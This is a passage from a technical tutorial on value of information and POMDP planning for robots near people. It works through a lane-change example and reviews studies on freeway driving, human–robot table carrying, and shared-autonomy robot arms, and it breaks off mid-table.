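"Free" means without delay or discomfort, as well as without charge. The agent must also update its belief by Bayes' rule and then choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Graves extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of what may have been brake lights, provided the agent follows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's generalised updating rule.

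The same decisions must remain available after the observation, and observing must not change how good each one is in any given hidden state. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel for its suspense and can look up the villain first. The information is free, but it spoils the book. The example also shows that the update must include everything the agent learns. The reader learns who the villain is and also that they now know it, and only the second ruins the suspense. A nudge could cause a similar problem on the road if the gap behind the other car closed while the driver was reacting, because dropping behind would then be a worse option.

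The rule that free information never hurts assumes that gathering it doesn't change the hidden state, which is doubtful with people. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the driver will yield, so merging at once has an expected cost of 2. A free nudge that left the driver's willingness unchanged would lower the expected cost to 0.92. Now suppose that 10% of the yielding drivers who brake are annoyed by the nudge and close the gap before the car can merge. The expected cost of nudging is then 2.54, which is worse than merging at once, even though the nudge is free and the car has correctly allowed for the annoyance.

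A further premise is that the hidden state doesn't depend on what the agent would have chosen without looking. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes another case, in which a psychologist predicts which of two boxes someone will take if they have no evidence about the contents, and puts a dollar in that box. The person can then read a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. They can expect to get the dollar if they don't read the note, but if they read it, they will follow it and get 90 cents on average. The argument assumes causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they bring about. Something similar might happen on a road if a driver anticipated the car's usual move and made room for it.

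The guarantee holds on average, under the agent's own probabilities. In 4% of lane changes in the running example, the driver brakes after the nudge but does not yield. The car then merges at a cost of 20, whereas without the nudge it would have dropped behind at a cost of 4. The nudge is still worthwhile on average, but only if the response model is right about how often this happens. If the model is wrong, even free information can raise the true expected cost.

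### Measuring the value in simulated traffic

A real car interacts with many drivers over many steps, so nobody can work out the value of information about them from a small table. Sunberg and colleagues estimated it by simulation in 2017. Their automated car started in the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway and had to reach the leftmost, with up to ten vehicles nearby. They compared how well it did with and without knowledge of the other drivers' hidden states.

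The simulated drivers choose their acceleration with the *Intelligent Driver Model*, which traffic researchers developed to simulate the flow of many vehicles. For a car with speed $v$ and a gap $g$ to the car ahead, the acceleration is

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{g^*}{g}\right)^2\right], \qquad g^* = g_0 + Tv + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{\bar a\, \bar b}},$$

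with $a = \bar a$. Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, and $\delta$ a fixed exponent. The car speeds up when it is below its desired speed and slows down when the gap is shorter than the desired gap $g^*$. A small random term adds variation.

A companion model called MOBIL governs lane changes. A driver changes lanes if doing so would not force the car behind in the new lane to brake too hard, and if the benefit exceeds a threshold. The benefit is the driver's own gain in acceleration, plus the neighbours' gain multiplied by the driver's politeness.

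Each driver's hidden state consists of the parameters below, which range from timid to aggressive. A "normal" driver is halfway between the two.

| Parameter | Timid | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Desired speed, $v_0$ (m/s) | 27.8 | 38.9 |
| Desired time gap, $T$ (s) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap when stationary, $g_0$ (m) | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum acceleration, $\bar a$ (m/s²) | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Desired deceleration, $\bar b$ (m/s²) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
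| Politeness | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Braking considered safe for the follower (m/s²) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Threshold for changing lanes (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Sunberg and colleagues measured efficiency by the average time to reach the left lane, and safety by how often any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s². Crashes can't happen in the simulation, so they used hard braking as a proxy for danger. They ran each planner 500 times at each of six settings of the trade-off between speed and safety.

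When the parameters varied independently, a planner that knew every driver's hidden state took 50% less time to reach the left lane than one that assumed every driver was normal, saving 9.0 seconds when both averaged 0.5 hard brakes per run. When both took 10 seconds on average, the planner that knew the hidden states caused 0.40 fewer hard brakes per run, also a 50% reduction.

A planner that kept a full belief about each driver and allowed for future observations closed about half of this gap. A certainty-equivalent planner, which used only the most likely hidden state, did little better than the one that assumed everyone was normal. When aggressiveness determined all the parameters, both inference methods closed the gap completely. At a correlation of 0.75, they closed most of it.

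Correlation between driver parameters matters so much because the simulated drivers spend most of their time near their desired speed. By watching them, the car can easily estimate that speed but learns little about the parameters that govern how a driver will respond to the car. If fast drivers also leave short gaps and brake late, the car can infer those other parameters from speed.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, gave the car 1,000 metres to complete its three lane changes. They counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed below 15 m/s, and ran 5,000 simulations for each setting of each planner. They added a more cautious baseline that accounts for differences between drivers but treats each driver's character as redrawn at every time step, so it plans as if it will learn nothing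 about them. This baseline was fairly safe but reached the left lane in at most 80% of runs at any setting. Assuming all drivers were normal led to many successful runs but also many unsafe ones.

The most complete planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50% compared with these two baselines. When the parameters were independent, it still performed well below a planner with perfect knowledge, but when they were fully correlated, even a planner that acted on the average of its belief came close to that level.

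The advantage held up reasonably well when Sunberg and Kochenderfer gave the planners the wrong correlation. Performance dropped more when drivers were more varied than the planners assumed, but hardly at all when they were less varied, which is a reason to start with a wide range of possible drivers. Their main reservation is that the driver models leave out changing intentions and may not represent individual drivers accurately.

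The gap in these studies can include more than the value of perfect information, because a planner that assumes everyone is normal also ignores its own uncertainty. In the running example, a similar planner would be certain that the driver will yield, so it would merge, at an expected cost of 8. Perfect knowledge lowers the expected cost by 6.4, to 1.6. But 4 of that reduction comes from avoiding overconfidence, which the car could do by dropping behind without learning anything, so the information is worth only the remaining 2.4. Overconfidence may also inflate the 9-second difference, though the studies don't allow the two effects to be separated precisely.

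The gap also doesn't measure the value of deliberate probing, because planners that infer hidden states learn from whatever other drivers do, including their reactions to moves the car would have made anyway. If a driver in the running example revealed as much in ordinary traffic as after a nudge, the car would gain 1.52 just by watching and could avoid the loss from nudging.

The closest comparison in the 2020 study is between the most complete planner and QMDP, which considers the full belief but assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action, so it assigns no value to gathering information. The complete planner did much better when the parameters were independent, but that could also be because it handles lasting uncertainty more carefully. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that the car can complete this task without sacrificing reward to gather information, which they say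 is why the complete planner beat QMDP only in certain cases.

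## Planning over beliefs about a person

The most complete planner in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's 2020 freeway study modelled its lane changes as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. A POMDP describes a sequence of decisions in which the decision-maker has to infer part of the state. For a robot near a person, the state is the pair $(x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the physical situation and $\theta$ is the person's hidden state. The robot picks an action $a$, observes the person's reaction $h$, and incurs a task penalty $c(x, a, \theta)$ for delay, discomfort and danger. In the freeway study, $x$ was the positions and velocities of the cars, and $\theta$ was a set of eight driving parameters for each of the other drivers.

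The hidden state may also change during the encounter. If $P(\theta' \mid x, a, \theta)$ is the chance that it changes from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the new belief is

$$b'(\theta') \propto \sum_\theta P(\theta' \mid x, a, \theta)\, P(h \mid x, a, \theta)\, b(\theta).$$

This lets a POMDP represent a driver who turns aggressive when another car nudges toward the lane. If $\theta$ never changes, the formula reduces to the version of Bayes' rule in the running example.

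### Where a probe gets its value

Let $J_n(x, b)$ be the lowest expected cost that the robot can achieve with $n$ steps left, starting from situation $x$ and belief $b$. The *Bellman equation* builds this up from the last step backwards:

$$J_n(x,b) = \min_a \left\{ \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, c(x,a,\theta) + \sum_h P(h \mid x,a)\, J_{n-1}(x', b'_h) \right\},$$

where $x'$ is the physical situation that follows from $a$ and $h$. The first sum is the expected cost of the step itself. The second averages over the person's possible reactions, and for each reaction it uses the best cost achievable from the updated belief $b'_h$. No term rewards information, so a probe can be worth its cost only by making the second sum smaller.

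In the lane change, let $p$ be the probability that the driver yields. With only the final decision left, the best expected cost is

$$J_1(p) = \min\{20(1-p),\; 4\}.$$

$J_1(p)$ stays at 4 until $p$ reaches 0.8, where merging becomes the better choice, and then falls in a straight line to 0. The two beliefs that can follow a nudge, 0.93 and 0.14, average 0.60 when weighted by their probabilities, but the weighted average of $J_1$ at those beliefs is 1.52 lower than $J_1(0.60)$. This difference is the value of information calculated earlier. It arises because the two beliefs lie on opposite sides of the bend at 0.8, and it would be zero if both lay on the same straight piece.

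The same equation determines how often to probe. Suppose the car can nudge repeatedly, at 0.4 each time, and the driver's reactions are independent given the driver's type.

| Most nudges allowed | Lowest expected total cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 2.65 |
| No limit | 2.63 |

With no limit, the best plan is to nudge, then drop behind if the driver doesn't brake. If the driver brakes, the car nudges again. If the driver brakes a second time, the car merges, because the remaining risk has an expected cost of 0.16, which is less than the cost of another nudge. If the driver brakes once and then doesn't, the belief returns to 0.60 and the car starts again. Under the exact solution, the car stops probing as soon as another probe would raise the expected total cost.

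"Optimal" here means optimal if the response model is right. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of non-yielding drivers will brake after a nudge, but half actually do, perhaps from surprise. If the car nudges once and merges if the driver brakes, its expected cost is 2.88 under the model but 5.44 in reality. Dropping behind immediately would be better, at a cost of 4. The nudging plan becomes worse than dropping behind once more than about 28% of non-yielding drivers brake.

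### Why exact planning does not scale

The lane change has one uncertain number, so its Bellman equation is easy to solve. If each of ten nearby drivers could have any of five characters, there would be almost ten million combinations, and a general belief would need a probability for each. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, call this rapid growth in combinations as drivers are added the curse of dimensionality. They distinguish it from the curse of history, the growth in possible sequences of actions and observations as the planner looks further ahead.

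A planner can lay out those sequences as a *belief tree*. Each node is a belief, with a branch for each action and then a branch for each reaction the robot might observe. With $|A|$ actions, $|Z|$ possible observations and a depth of $D$ steps, the tree has on the order of $|A|^D|Z|^D$ nodes. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's car had up to ten actions and a search depth of 40 steps. Even if other drivers could react in only two ways, the full tree would have about $10^{52}$ nodes. Solving finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists doubt that any efficient general method exists for such problems.

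Some solvers compute a policy *offline*, before the robot starts, so the robot only has to look up an action for its current belief. *Online* solvers use receding-horizon planning from the current belief. This avoids preparing for beliefs that never occur, but the robot has to finish each search before its next move.

### Tracking only what is hidden

A robot can usually measure much of the state directly, so a *mixed-observability* model keeps a belief over the hidden part only. This rewrites the same POMDP exactly, so the robot's incentive to probe is unchanged.

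*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) uses such a model for a robot and a person carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door, which lets its sensor detect the exit, or so that the robot faces away from it. The person doesn't know that the first way is better. The hidden state is the person's *adaptability* $\alpha$, the probability of switching to the robot's strategy after the two have disagreed. It takes one of five values from 0 to 1. The observable part of the state, which includes the table's angle and both partners' strategies over the last three steps, has 734 values. The model therefore has 3,670 states, but in each observed situation the robot's belief needs only five probabilities.

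The robot learns about $\alpha$ only when the partners disagree. If it goes along with the person from the start, it can't find out whether the person would have adapted. Suppose the robot starts with equal belief in all five values and the person refuses to switch. Ignoring the model's small allowance for random actions, the refusal multiplies the probability of each value by $1-\alpha$ and lowers the robot's average estimate of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to 0.17. Insisting also gives the person a chance to adopt the better strategy, so the robot is both testing the person and trying to influence them.

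Nikolaidis and colleagues computed the robot's policy offline with SARSOP, a solver that works from a sample of reachable beliefs. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rotate a simulated table by clicking buttons, and kept 69 responses from people who initially preferred the worse strategy. Some worked with the adaptive robot and some with a robot that always insisted. Others did *cross-training*, in which the person and the robot swap roles so the robot can learn the person's preference.

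With the adaptive robot, 57% of participants switched to the better strategy, compared with 26% after cross-training ($p = 0.036$). Participants also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted ($p = 0.048$), but satisfaction did not differ significantly. This is evidence that a robot can usefully insist for a while and then give in. The study doesn't isolate the benefit of probing, because no group worked with a robot that inferred adaptability without planning to learn about it.

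In an earlier pilot with 30 people, a wrong model of how people respond misled the robot. The model assumed that people remember only one previous step. In 23% of the samples, the person and the robot kept switching strategies at the same time and failing to match. When the person returned to their original strategy, the robot interpreted this as adapting to its own previous action, and so judged a stubborn person to be adaptable. Assuming that people remember three steps corrected the mistake. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, later reported that mutual adaptation made teams more effective than having only the robot adapt, while maintaining people's trust.

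### A hidden state that stays fixed

In *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016) assume that the hidden state $\theta$ stays constant or changes in a fully predictable way. If the robot knew $\theta$, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process, with chance events but no hidden state. A *POMDP-lite* is therefore a set of such processes, one for each value of $\theta$, and the robot has to find out which one it is in. The model cannot represent a driver who might or might not become aggressive after a nudge, but the robot's incentive to probe is otherwise unchanged.

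Exact planning is still too slow for large problems of this kind, so Chen and colleagues make a second simplification. Their algorithm doesn't update the belief inside the plan. Instead it gives each action a bonus for how much it is expected to change the belief,

$$\beta \sum_h P(h \mid x,a) \sum_\theta |b'_h(\theta) - b(\theta)|,$$

where $\beta$ is a weight that the designer chooses. The robot updates its real belief after each reaction and then plans again. The model is a special kind of POMDP, but this way of solving it is explicit dual control, because the reward for learning is separate from the task.

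In the lane change, the nudge earns a bonus of $0.77\beta$ and the hard cut-in $0.94\beta$. The plan doesn't account for the coming change in belief, so its cost for the final decision is 4 whatever the car does first. The car nudges when $\beta$ is above about 0.52, because the nudge's bonus then exceeds 0.4. Above about 6.4, the car chooses the hard cut-in, which the exact solution never chooses.

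Chen and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\beta$ the algorithm is near-optimal in all but a limited number of steps. But the $\beta$ in the proof grows with the square of the number of states, and in practice they typically used much smaller values. The guarantee is also weak for a lane change, which lasts so few steps that all of them could be among the exceptions.

The algorithm still did well on standard test problems. In one, a robot on a grid collects rocks that may be good or bad and can use moves to get a closer look at them. On a small version, the algorithm scored 21.0, close to SARSOP's 21.5, while the same kind of planner without the bonus scored 15.1. In a version of the game Battleship, the bonus raised the score only from 57.5 to 58.2, presumably because every shot reveals something even without the bonus.

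#### Safe exploration in a lane change

The 2018 study by Chen and colleagues applied POMDP-lite to driving. The hidden state is whether the other driver is aggressive or conservative. In the model, that driver's acceleration depends on this trait, both cars' speeds and distances to the possible collision point, and both cars' actions in the last two steps. Predictions were poor without the recent actions, but including more than two steps added little.

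The data came from ten licensed drivers in a driving simulator. Each drove eight times acting as an aggressive driver and eight times acting as a conservative one. An experimenter controlled the "robot" car and drove carefully.

The experimenter's driving also guided the robot's exploration. For each situation and action, the planner multiplies the bonus by a safety score,

$$\frac{0.05 + n}{5.05 + n},$$

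where $n$ is the number of times the experimenter took that action in that situation. The score is 0.01 for an action that the experimenter never took, 0.50 after five uses and 0.80 after twenty. It reduces only the reward for learning, so the robot may still take a dangerous action if the task reward is high enough. It also gives a low score to any safe action that the experimenter happened not to use.

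Chen and colleagues prove that this guided planner is also near-optimal, but the proof requires $\beta$ to grow as the smallest safety score shrinks. If the smallest score were 0.01, $\beta$ would need to be about 100 times larger, which would restore the full bonus even for actions the experimenter never took. They chose $\beta$ by testing which value worked best without guidance, so the proof probably doesn't cover the planner they ran.

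They compared the guided planner with three others: the same planner without guidance, a myopic planner with no bonus, and a simple rule that explored for two steps and then continued only if the other driver slowed down. The tests covered lane changes, merges and intersections, with 200 simulated runs for each of six starting situations. The other driver was also simulated, using the model that Chen and colleagues had fitted to the ten participants, and was equally likely to be aggressive or conservative.

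When the cars started far apart or the robot car started slowly, both exploring planners reached the goal much sooner than the myopic planner and the simple rule. Under these conditions, near misses, when the cars were less than a second from colliding at their current speeds, occurred in under 2% of runs for every planner. When the robot car started fast and close to the other driver, exploring without guidance saved time but caused many near misses. At the intersection, the near-miss rate exceeded the 35% that an older traffic study estimated for everyday driving. Guidance lowered the rate significantly in all three tasks.

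The comparison with the myopic planner is useful because the two planners differ only in the bonus. But the robot's model of other drivers was essentially the one that generated their behaviour, so the study shows how well probing works when that model is nearly right.

### Searching a sample of futures

Another way to keep planning manageable is to explore only part of the belief tree. Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced POMCP, an algorithm that does this by running repeated simulations. It needs only a simulator of the problem, not an explicit table of probabilities, and they used it on a problem with about $10^{56}$ states.

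Each simulation draws a hidden state from the robot's belief and follows one path through the tree. At each node, the algorithm picks an action by balancing its average cost so far against how rarely earlier simulations tried it. In terms of costs, it picks the action with the lowest

$$\bar{C}(a) - \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar{C}(a)$ is the average cost after choosing $a$, $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ at this node, $N$ is the number of visits to the node, and $\kappa$ sets how much the search explores.

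Suppose the car has run 100 simulations of the lane change with $\kappa = 5$ and, for simplicity, considers only one preliminary action, the nudge. The counts might be as follows.

| Action | Times tried | Average cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 5 | 8.00 | 3.20 |
| Drop behind | 35 | 4.00 | 2.19 |
| Nudge | 60 | 3.27 | 1.88 |

The next simulation runs like this:

1. The algorithm draws a driver from the belief. It gets a non-yielding one, which happens 40% of the time.
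2. The nudge has the lowest score, so the simulated car nudges, at a cost of 0.4.
3. The simulator draws the driver's reaction. This driver happens to brake, which non-yielding drivers do 10% of the time.
4. The simulation reaches the node for "nudged, driver braked", which earlier simulations have visited 35 times. Merging has an average cost of 0.80 over 25 tries there, and dropping behind 4.00 over 10. Merging has the lower score, so the car merges.
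5. The driver doesn't yield, and merging has a cost of 20.
6. The algorithm updates its averages. Merging after braking rises from 0.80 to 1.54, and nudging rises from 3.27 to 3.55.

At step 4, the simulator has already fixed the driver's type, but the planner chooses an action using only the averages at that node. Simulations with both types of driver pass through the node, so the averages include the risk that a braking driver won't yield. With enough simulations, the estimated cost of nudging approaches the exact value of 2.88, and the car nudges without any bonus for learning.

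DESPOT, the algorithm from Ye and colleagues, instead fixes $K$ random scenarios before it searches. In the lane change, a scenario would be a driver type and a random number between 0 and 1. After a nudge, a yielding driver brakes if the number is below 0.9, and a non-yielding driver brakes if it is below 0.1. The algorithm searches for one plan that does well across all the scenarios. The search tree has on the order of $|A|^D K$ nodes, since it includes only reactions that occur in some scenario. Ye and colleagues found that 500 scenarios can be enough for some very large problems, and used the method to steer a self-driving golf cart among pedestrians.

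#### Reactions measured on a continuous scale

Both algorithms can ignore the value of information when reactions are continuous. If the car observes the driver's exact deceleration, no two simulations produce the same number, so each creates its own node. The search then plans from each node as if the car knew the driver's type. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) prove in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* that one such algorithm converges to the same choices as QMDP, which gives no value to gathering information.

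The POMCPOW algorithm limits how many different driver reactions the search can create. Later simulations reuse an existing reaction, and the algorithm weights each simulated driver by how likely that driver was to produce it. A deceleration of 2 m/s² can then lead to a node that contains mostly yielding drivers and a few non-yielding ones. The weighting requires a formula for the likelihood of each reaction, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator.

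Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared the solvers on several problems, including the three below. In "Light Dark", an agent has to stop at a target, but it must first move to a lit area elsewhere to locate itself accurately. In "Sub Hunt", a submarine can find its target with sonar, but this alerts the target and makes it harder to hit. The driving problem is much like the one in their 2020 study. Higher scores are better.

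| Solver | Light Dark | Sub Hunt | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 30.9 |
| POMCP with a limit on new reactions but no weights | −7.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | – |

POMCPOW did far better where the agent had to give something up to get information, but DESPOT did best on the driving test, where the car could learn enough about other drivers just by watching them. Grouping observations into a few categories, as the running example does with "brakes" and "does not brake", restored POMCP and DESPOT to good scores on Light Dark. It barely helped on Sub Hunt, where each observation consists of eight sonar readings.

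### What the approximations give up

A planner can choose only from the actions on its list. If the list in the running example included the hard cut-in but not the nudge, the car's best expected cost would be 3.19 instead of 2.88, and if the cut-in itself had a cost above 2.31, the car wouldn't probe at all. The 2018 driving study gave the robot car three speed actions, plus the choice of when to change lanes, and its table of driver responses treated all distances between 5 and 20 metres alike. A planner using that table can't tell which gap within that range would make a probe both safe and informative. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) presents a search method for choosing among continuous actions that consistently outperformed POMCPOW in several simulations.

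Small samples tend to miss rare dangers. After a driver brakes in response to a nudge, there is still a 7% chance that the driver won't yield. A planner that draws only 20 scenarios from this belief has about a 24% chance of drawing no such driver, and merging then looks completely safe. If dropping behind carried a penalty of 1, the car would merge in those cases, although merging has a true expected penalty of 1.38. DESPOT partly guards against this by favouring simpler plans, because complicated ones are more likely to fit chance features of a small sample. POMCP has a related weakness, since a few unlucky simulations can keep the search from retrying a good action for a very long time.

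A search that stops too early may miss the benefit of a probe. Where the search tree ends, solvers such as POMCP and DESPOT estimate the remaining cost by following a simple default policy. Suppose the tree ends just after the driver reacts to the nudge, and the default policy is always to drop behind. The estimated cost of nudging is then 4.4, compared with 4 for dropping behind immediately, so the car never nudges. To find the benefit of nudging, the search would need either one more level or a default policy that merges when the driver brakes.

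## Planners that do not probe or look only one step ahead

A robot near a person may not have time to search through future beliefs. In *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, Javdani (2017) notes that POMDP solvers for continuous actions took several seconds to choose an action. That is too slow for a robot arm that someone is steering with a joystick. A planner can avoid most of the search by making a simple assumption about what the robot will know later. The table shows the results of four such assumptions in the lane change, when the car is allowed to take one preliminary action.

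| Planner | Assumption about future knowledge | First action | Cost the planner predicts | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | The best guess is already correct | Merge | 0 | 8 |
| Fixed belief | The belief will never change | Drop behind | 4 | 4 |
| QMDP | The car will know everything after its next action | Hold position | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| One-step value of information | The car will see one more reaction | Nudge | 2.88 | 2.88 |

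The true costs here assume that the response model is right.

### Four assumptions about future knowledge

A certainty-equivalent planner merges because the driver will probably yield. It would merge at any probability of yielding above 0.5, although merging is the better final decision only above 0.8.

Researchers in human–robot interaction often use a version called *predict-then-act*, in which the robot predicts the person's goal and then helps only with that goal. Many of these robots wait to help until the prediction passes a confidence threshold. This prevents rash mistakes like the merge, but the robot may do nothing useful in the meantime.

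A *fixed-belief* planner accounts fully for its current uncertainty but assumes that it will learn nothing more, so every preliminary action looks like a waste. Holding scores 4.3 and nudging scores 4.4, so the car drops behind instead. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes an earlier robot assistant by Hauser that plans this way. It finds the motion with the lowest expected cost across all the goals the user might have, follows it for a while, updates its belief and plans again. Replanning makes up for much of the false assumption if the robot's first movements keep its options open. Replanning can't help the car, because dropping behind ends the encounter.

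Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced QMDP. It scores each action by

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\Big[c(x,a,\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(x')\big]\Big],$$

where $V_\theta(x')$ is the lowest expected cost from the next situation for a robot that knows $\theta$. The exact solution chooses one later decision for each reaction the robot might see. QMDP chooses one for each hidden state, as though the robot could see the state itself. Its prediction is therefore never higher than the true optimal cost.

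In the lane change, a fully informed car has an expected cost of 1.6. QMDP assumes the car will be fully informed after any preliminary action, so it adds 1.6 to the cost of that action. The totals are 1.9 for holding, 2.0 for nudging and 3.1 for the hard cut-in, so the car holds position. But the car learns nothing by holding, so if it must then decide, it drops behind, for a total cost of 4.3.

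The *one-step* or *myopic* planner takes the value of the information it would get from the driver's next reaction and subtracts the penalty for getting it. It assumes that the car will make its final decision right after that reaction. The nudge has a value of 1.52 and a penalty of 0.4, so the car nudges.

If the car has time for more nudges, the one-step planner can repeat the calculation after each reaction. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, point out that this contradicts the calculation's assumption of a single look. The contradiction does no harm in the lane change, because the car still follows the exact solution's plan for unlimited nudges. After the driver brakes once, for example, another nudge would lower the expected cost from 1.38 to 1.16, so the car nudges again.

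### Why QMDP keeps waiting

Given more time, QMDP repeats its mistake. The car's belief hasn't changed, so the scores haven't either, and the car holds again. After ten steps, the waiting penalties total 3 and the belief is still the same.

A car using QMDP may wait too long even after it has learned something about the driver. It merges only when the driver is more than 98.1% likely to yield, and drops behind only when that probability is below 7.5%. Between those limits it holds, because QMDP always assumes that the next step will reveal whether the driver will yield.

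QMDP can still choose an informative action by accident. If traffic behind the car raised the penalty for holding to 0.5, nudging would become the delay with the smallest penalty, so the car would nudge. The planner would not count the value of seeing the driver's reaction, but the car would still learn from it.

QMDP can choose an action that only gathers information, which complicates a well-known criticism of it. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) argue in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* that QMDP never takes actions that would be pointless if the state were known. In their example, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 100, opening the other earns nothing, and listening loses 1 but reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that QMDP would open a door without listening. But the QMDP formula gives 50 for opening either door and 99 for listening, so QMDP would listen.

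The criticism does apply to a fixed-belief planner, which would score listening at 49 and open a door. It also applies to QMDP if the agent can delay with a smaller penalty than listening carries. If the agent could stand still for a penalty of 0.5, QMDP would score that at 99.5 and never listen. So QMDP may gather information, but it never accepts an extra penalty to do so.

### When one look is not enough

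The one-step planner misses cases like the earlier one, in which two nudges had value together but a single nudge had none. A less reliable probe can cause the same problem with the usual penalty for dropping behind. Suppose the car can only give a weaker nudge, after which 65% of yielding drivers and 35% of non-yielding drivers brake. If the driver brakes, the probability of yielding rises from 0.60 to 0.74. Otherwise, it falls to 0.45. Both are below 0.8, so the car drops behind either way and the nudge has no value.

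If the car looks twice and the driver brakes both times, which happens in about 30% of encounters, the probability that the driver will yield reaches 0.84 and the car merges. Merging then has an expected loss of 3.24 instead of 4, so the two looks reduce the expected loss by 0.23 on average, not counting the loss from looking.

At a penalty of 0.4 each, weak nudges are still not worth making. If the penalty were 0.1, the car could nudge once and try again only if the driver braked, for an average nudging penalty of about 0.15. Its expected total penalty would be 3.92, slightly better than dropping behind at once. With no limit on the number of nudges, the best plan has an expected total penalty of about 3.3. The one-step planner never starts nudging, because the first nudge looks worthless.

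Choosing observations greedily, one at a time, achieves at least about 63% of the best possible result if the measure being maximized is *submodular*, meaning that each new observation adds less when the robot already has more. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows that value of information is not submodular, even in simple models where observations are independent given the hidden state, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

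Spreading observations evenly can also be a mistake. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* considers how to divide a fixed number of measurements among options to pick the best one. With many identical options, it is often better to ignore some and measure the others more thoroughly. Similarly, a car choosing among several gaps might do better to test one driver twice than to test two drivers once each, although drivers move and gaps close during the tests.

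Heckerman and colleagues suggest a remedy that takes little computation. If no single observation is worth its penalty, the planner ranks the observations and values the first two as a group, then the first three, and so on. If any group is worth more than its total penalty, the planner makes the first observation in it and repeats the calculation. When the weak nudge carries a penalty of 0.1, the first two nudges are worth 0.23 and carry a total penalty of 0.2, so the car nudges. The method doesn't consider every sequence, and it counts the penalty for the whole group even though the planner could stop early. It would therefore reject two nudges with a penalty of 0.13 each, although a car that stopped nudging after one failure to brake would still gain slightly.

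Looking only one step ahead may do little harm when individual observations are strong. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of an expert system for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which choosing tests this way did not significantly reduce accuracy. The ordinary nudge produces strong observations, since a single reaction can move the robot's belief past 0.8.

### Helping before the goal is clear

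The best case for planning without probing comes from *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a robot both contribute to a task. A person might steer a robot arm toward an object with joysticks while software adds movements to help. The software isn't told which object the person wants, but the joystick inputs provide evidence throughout.

The 2015 paper by Javdani and colleagues uses QMDP for this problem. They also call it *hindsight optimization*, a name that Arora and colleagues give to planning as if uncertainty could never change. At each step, the software does the following:

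1. It reads the joystick and updates its belief about the person's goal. An input counts as evidence for a goal if it would be an efficient way to reach that goal.
2. For each goal, it calculates how costly it would be to finish from each nearby position, assuming that the person lets go and the robot completes the task alone.
3. It averages these costs using its belief and moves the arm in the direction that lowers the average fastest.

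If the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, the pulls toward them cancel and the software does nothing. If both objects are ahead, it moves the hand forward while the person's goal is still uncertain. The software updates its estimate of the goal only from the joystick, not from the arm's motion, because otherwise it would count its own movement toward a likely goal as further evidence for that goal.

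#### Grasping, feeding and gift-wrapping

In the first user study, ten people with robotics experience used the arm to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They tried QMDP and a predict-then-act method that gave more help as the hand got closer to an object. With QMDP, they finished faster ($p = 0.006$) and used the joysticks less ($p = 0.021$).

Participants didn't prefer QMDP, though. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (preferring the predict-then-act method) to 7 (preferring QMDP), which was not significantly different from neutral. They did feel significantly more in control with the predict-then-act method, and one complained that QMDP seemed to have "a mind of its own".

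Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) ran a harder test in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. People used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so users had to keep switching modes. The analysis covered 22 people, who also tried direct control and a fully autonomous robot that picked the bite itself.

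The predict-then-act method took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence required to help. With QMDP, the average trial lasted 18.5 seconds. Every bite first required turning the fork to point downward, which was the tedious part of the task. QMDP could help with that before identifying which bite the person wanted. Participants were faster with QMDP than with the predict-then-act method ($p < 0.001$), succeeded more often ($p = 0.0498$) and this time ranked it higher ($p = 0.006$). The fully autonomous robot was faster still, but some people disliked not being able to choose their food.

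In a third study, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two could not work on the same box at once. The analysis included 26 of the 28 participants. The QMDP robot kept adjusting to the person's likely next box. A predict-then-act robot committed to a box once its prediction reached 50% confidence, and a third robot followed a fixed random order.

| | QMDP | Predict-then-act | Fixed order |
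|---|---|---|---|
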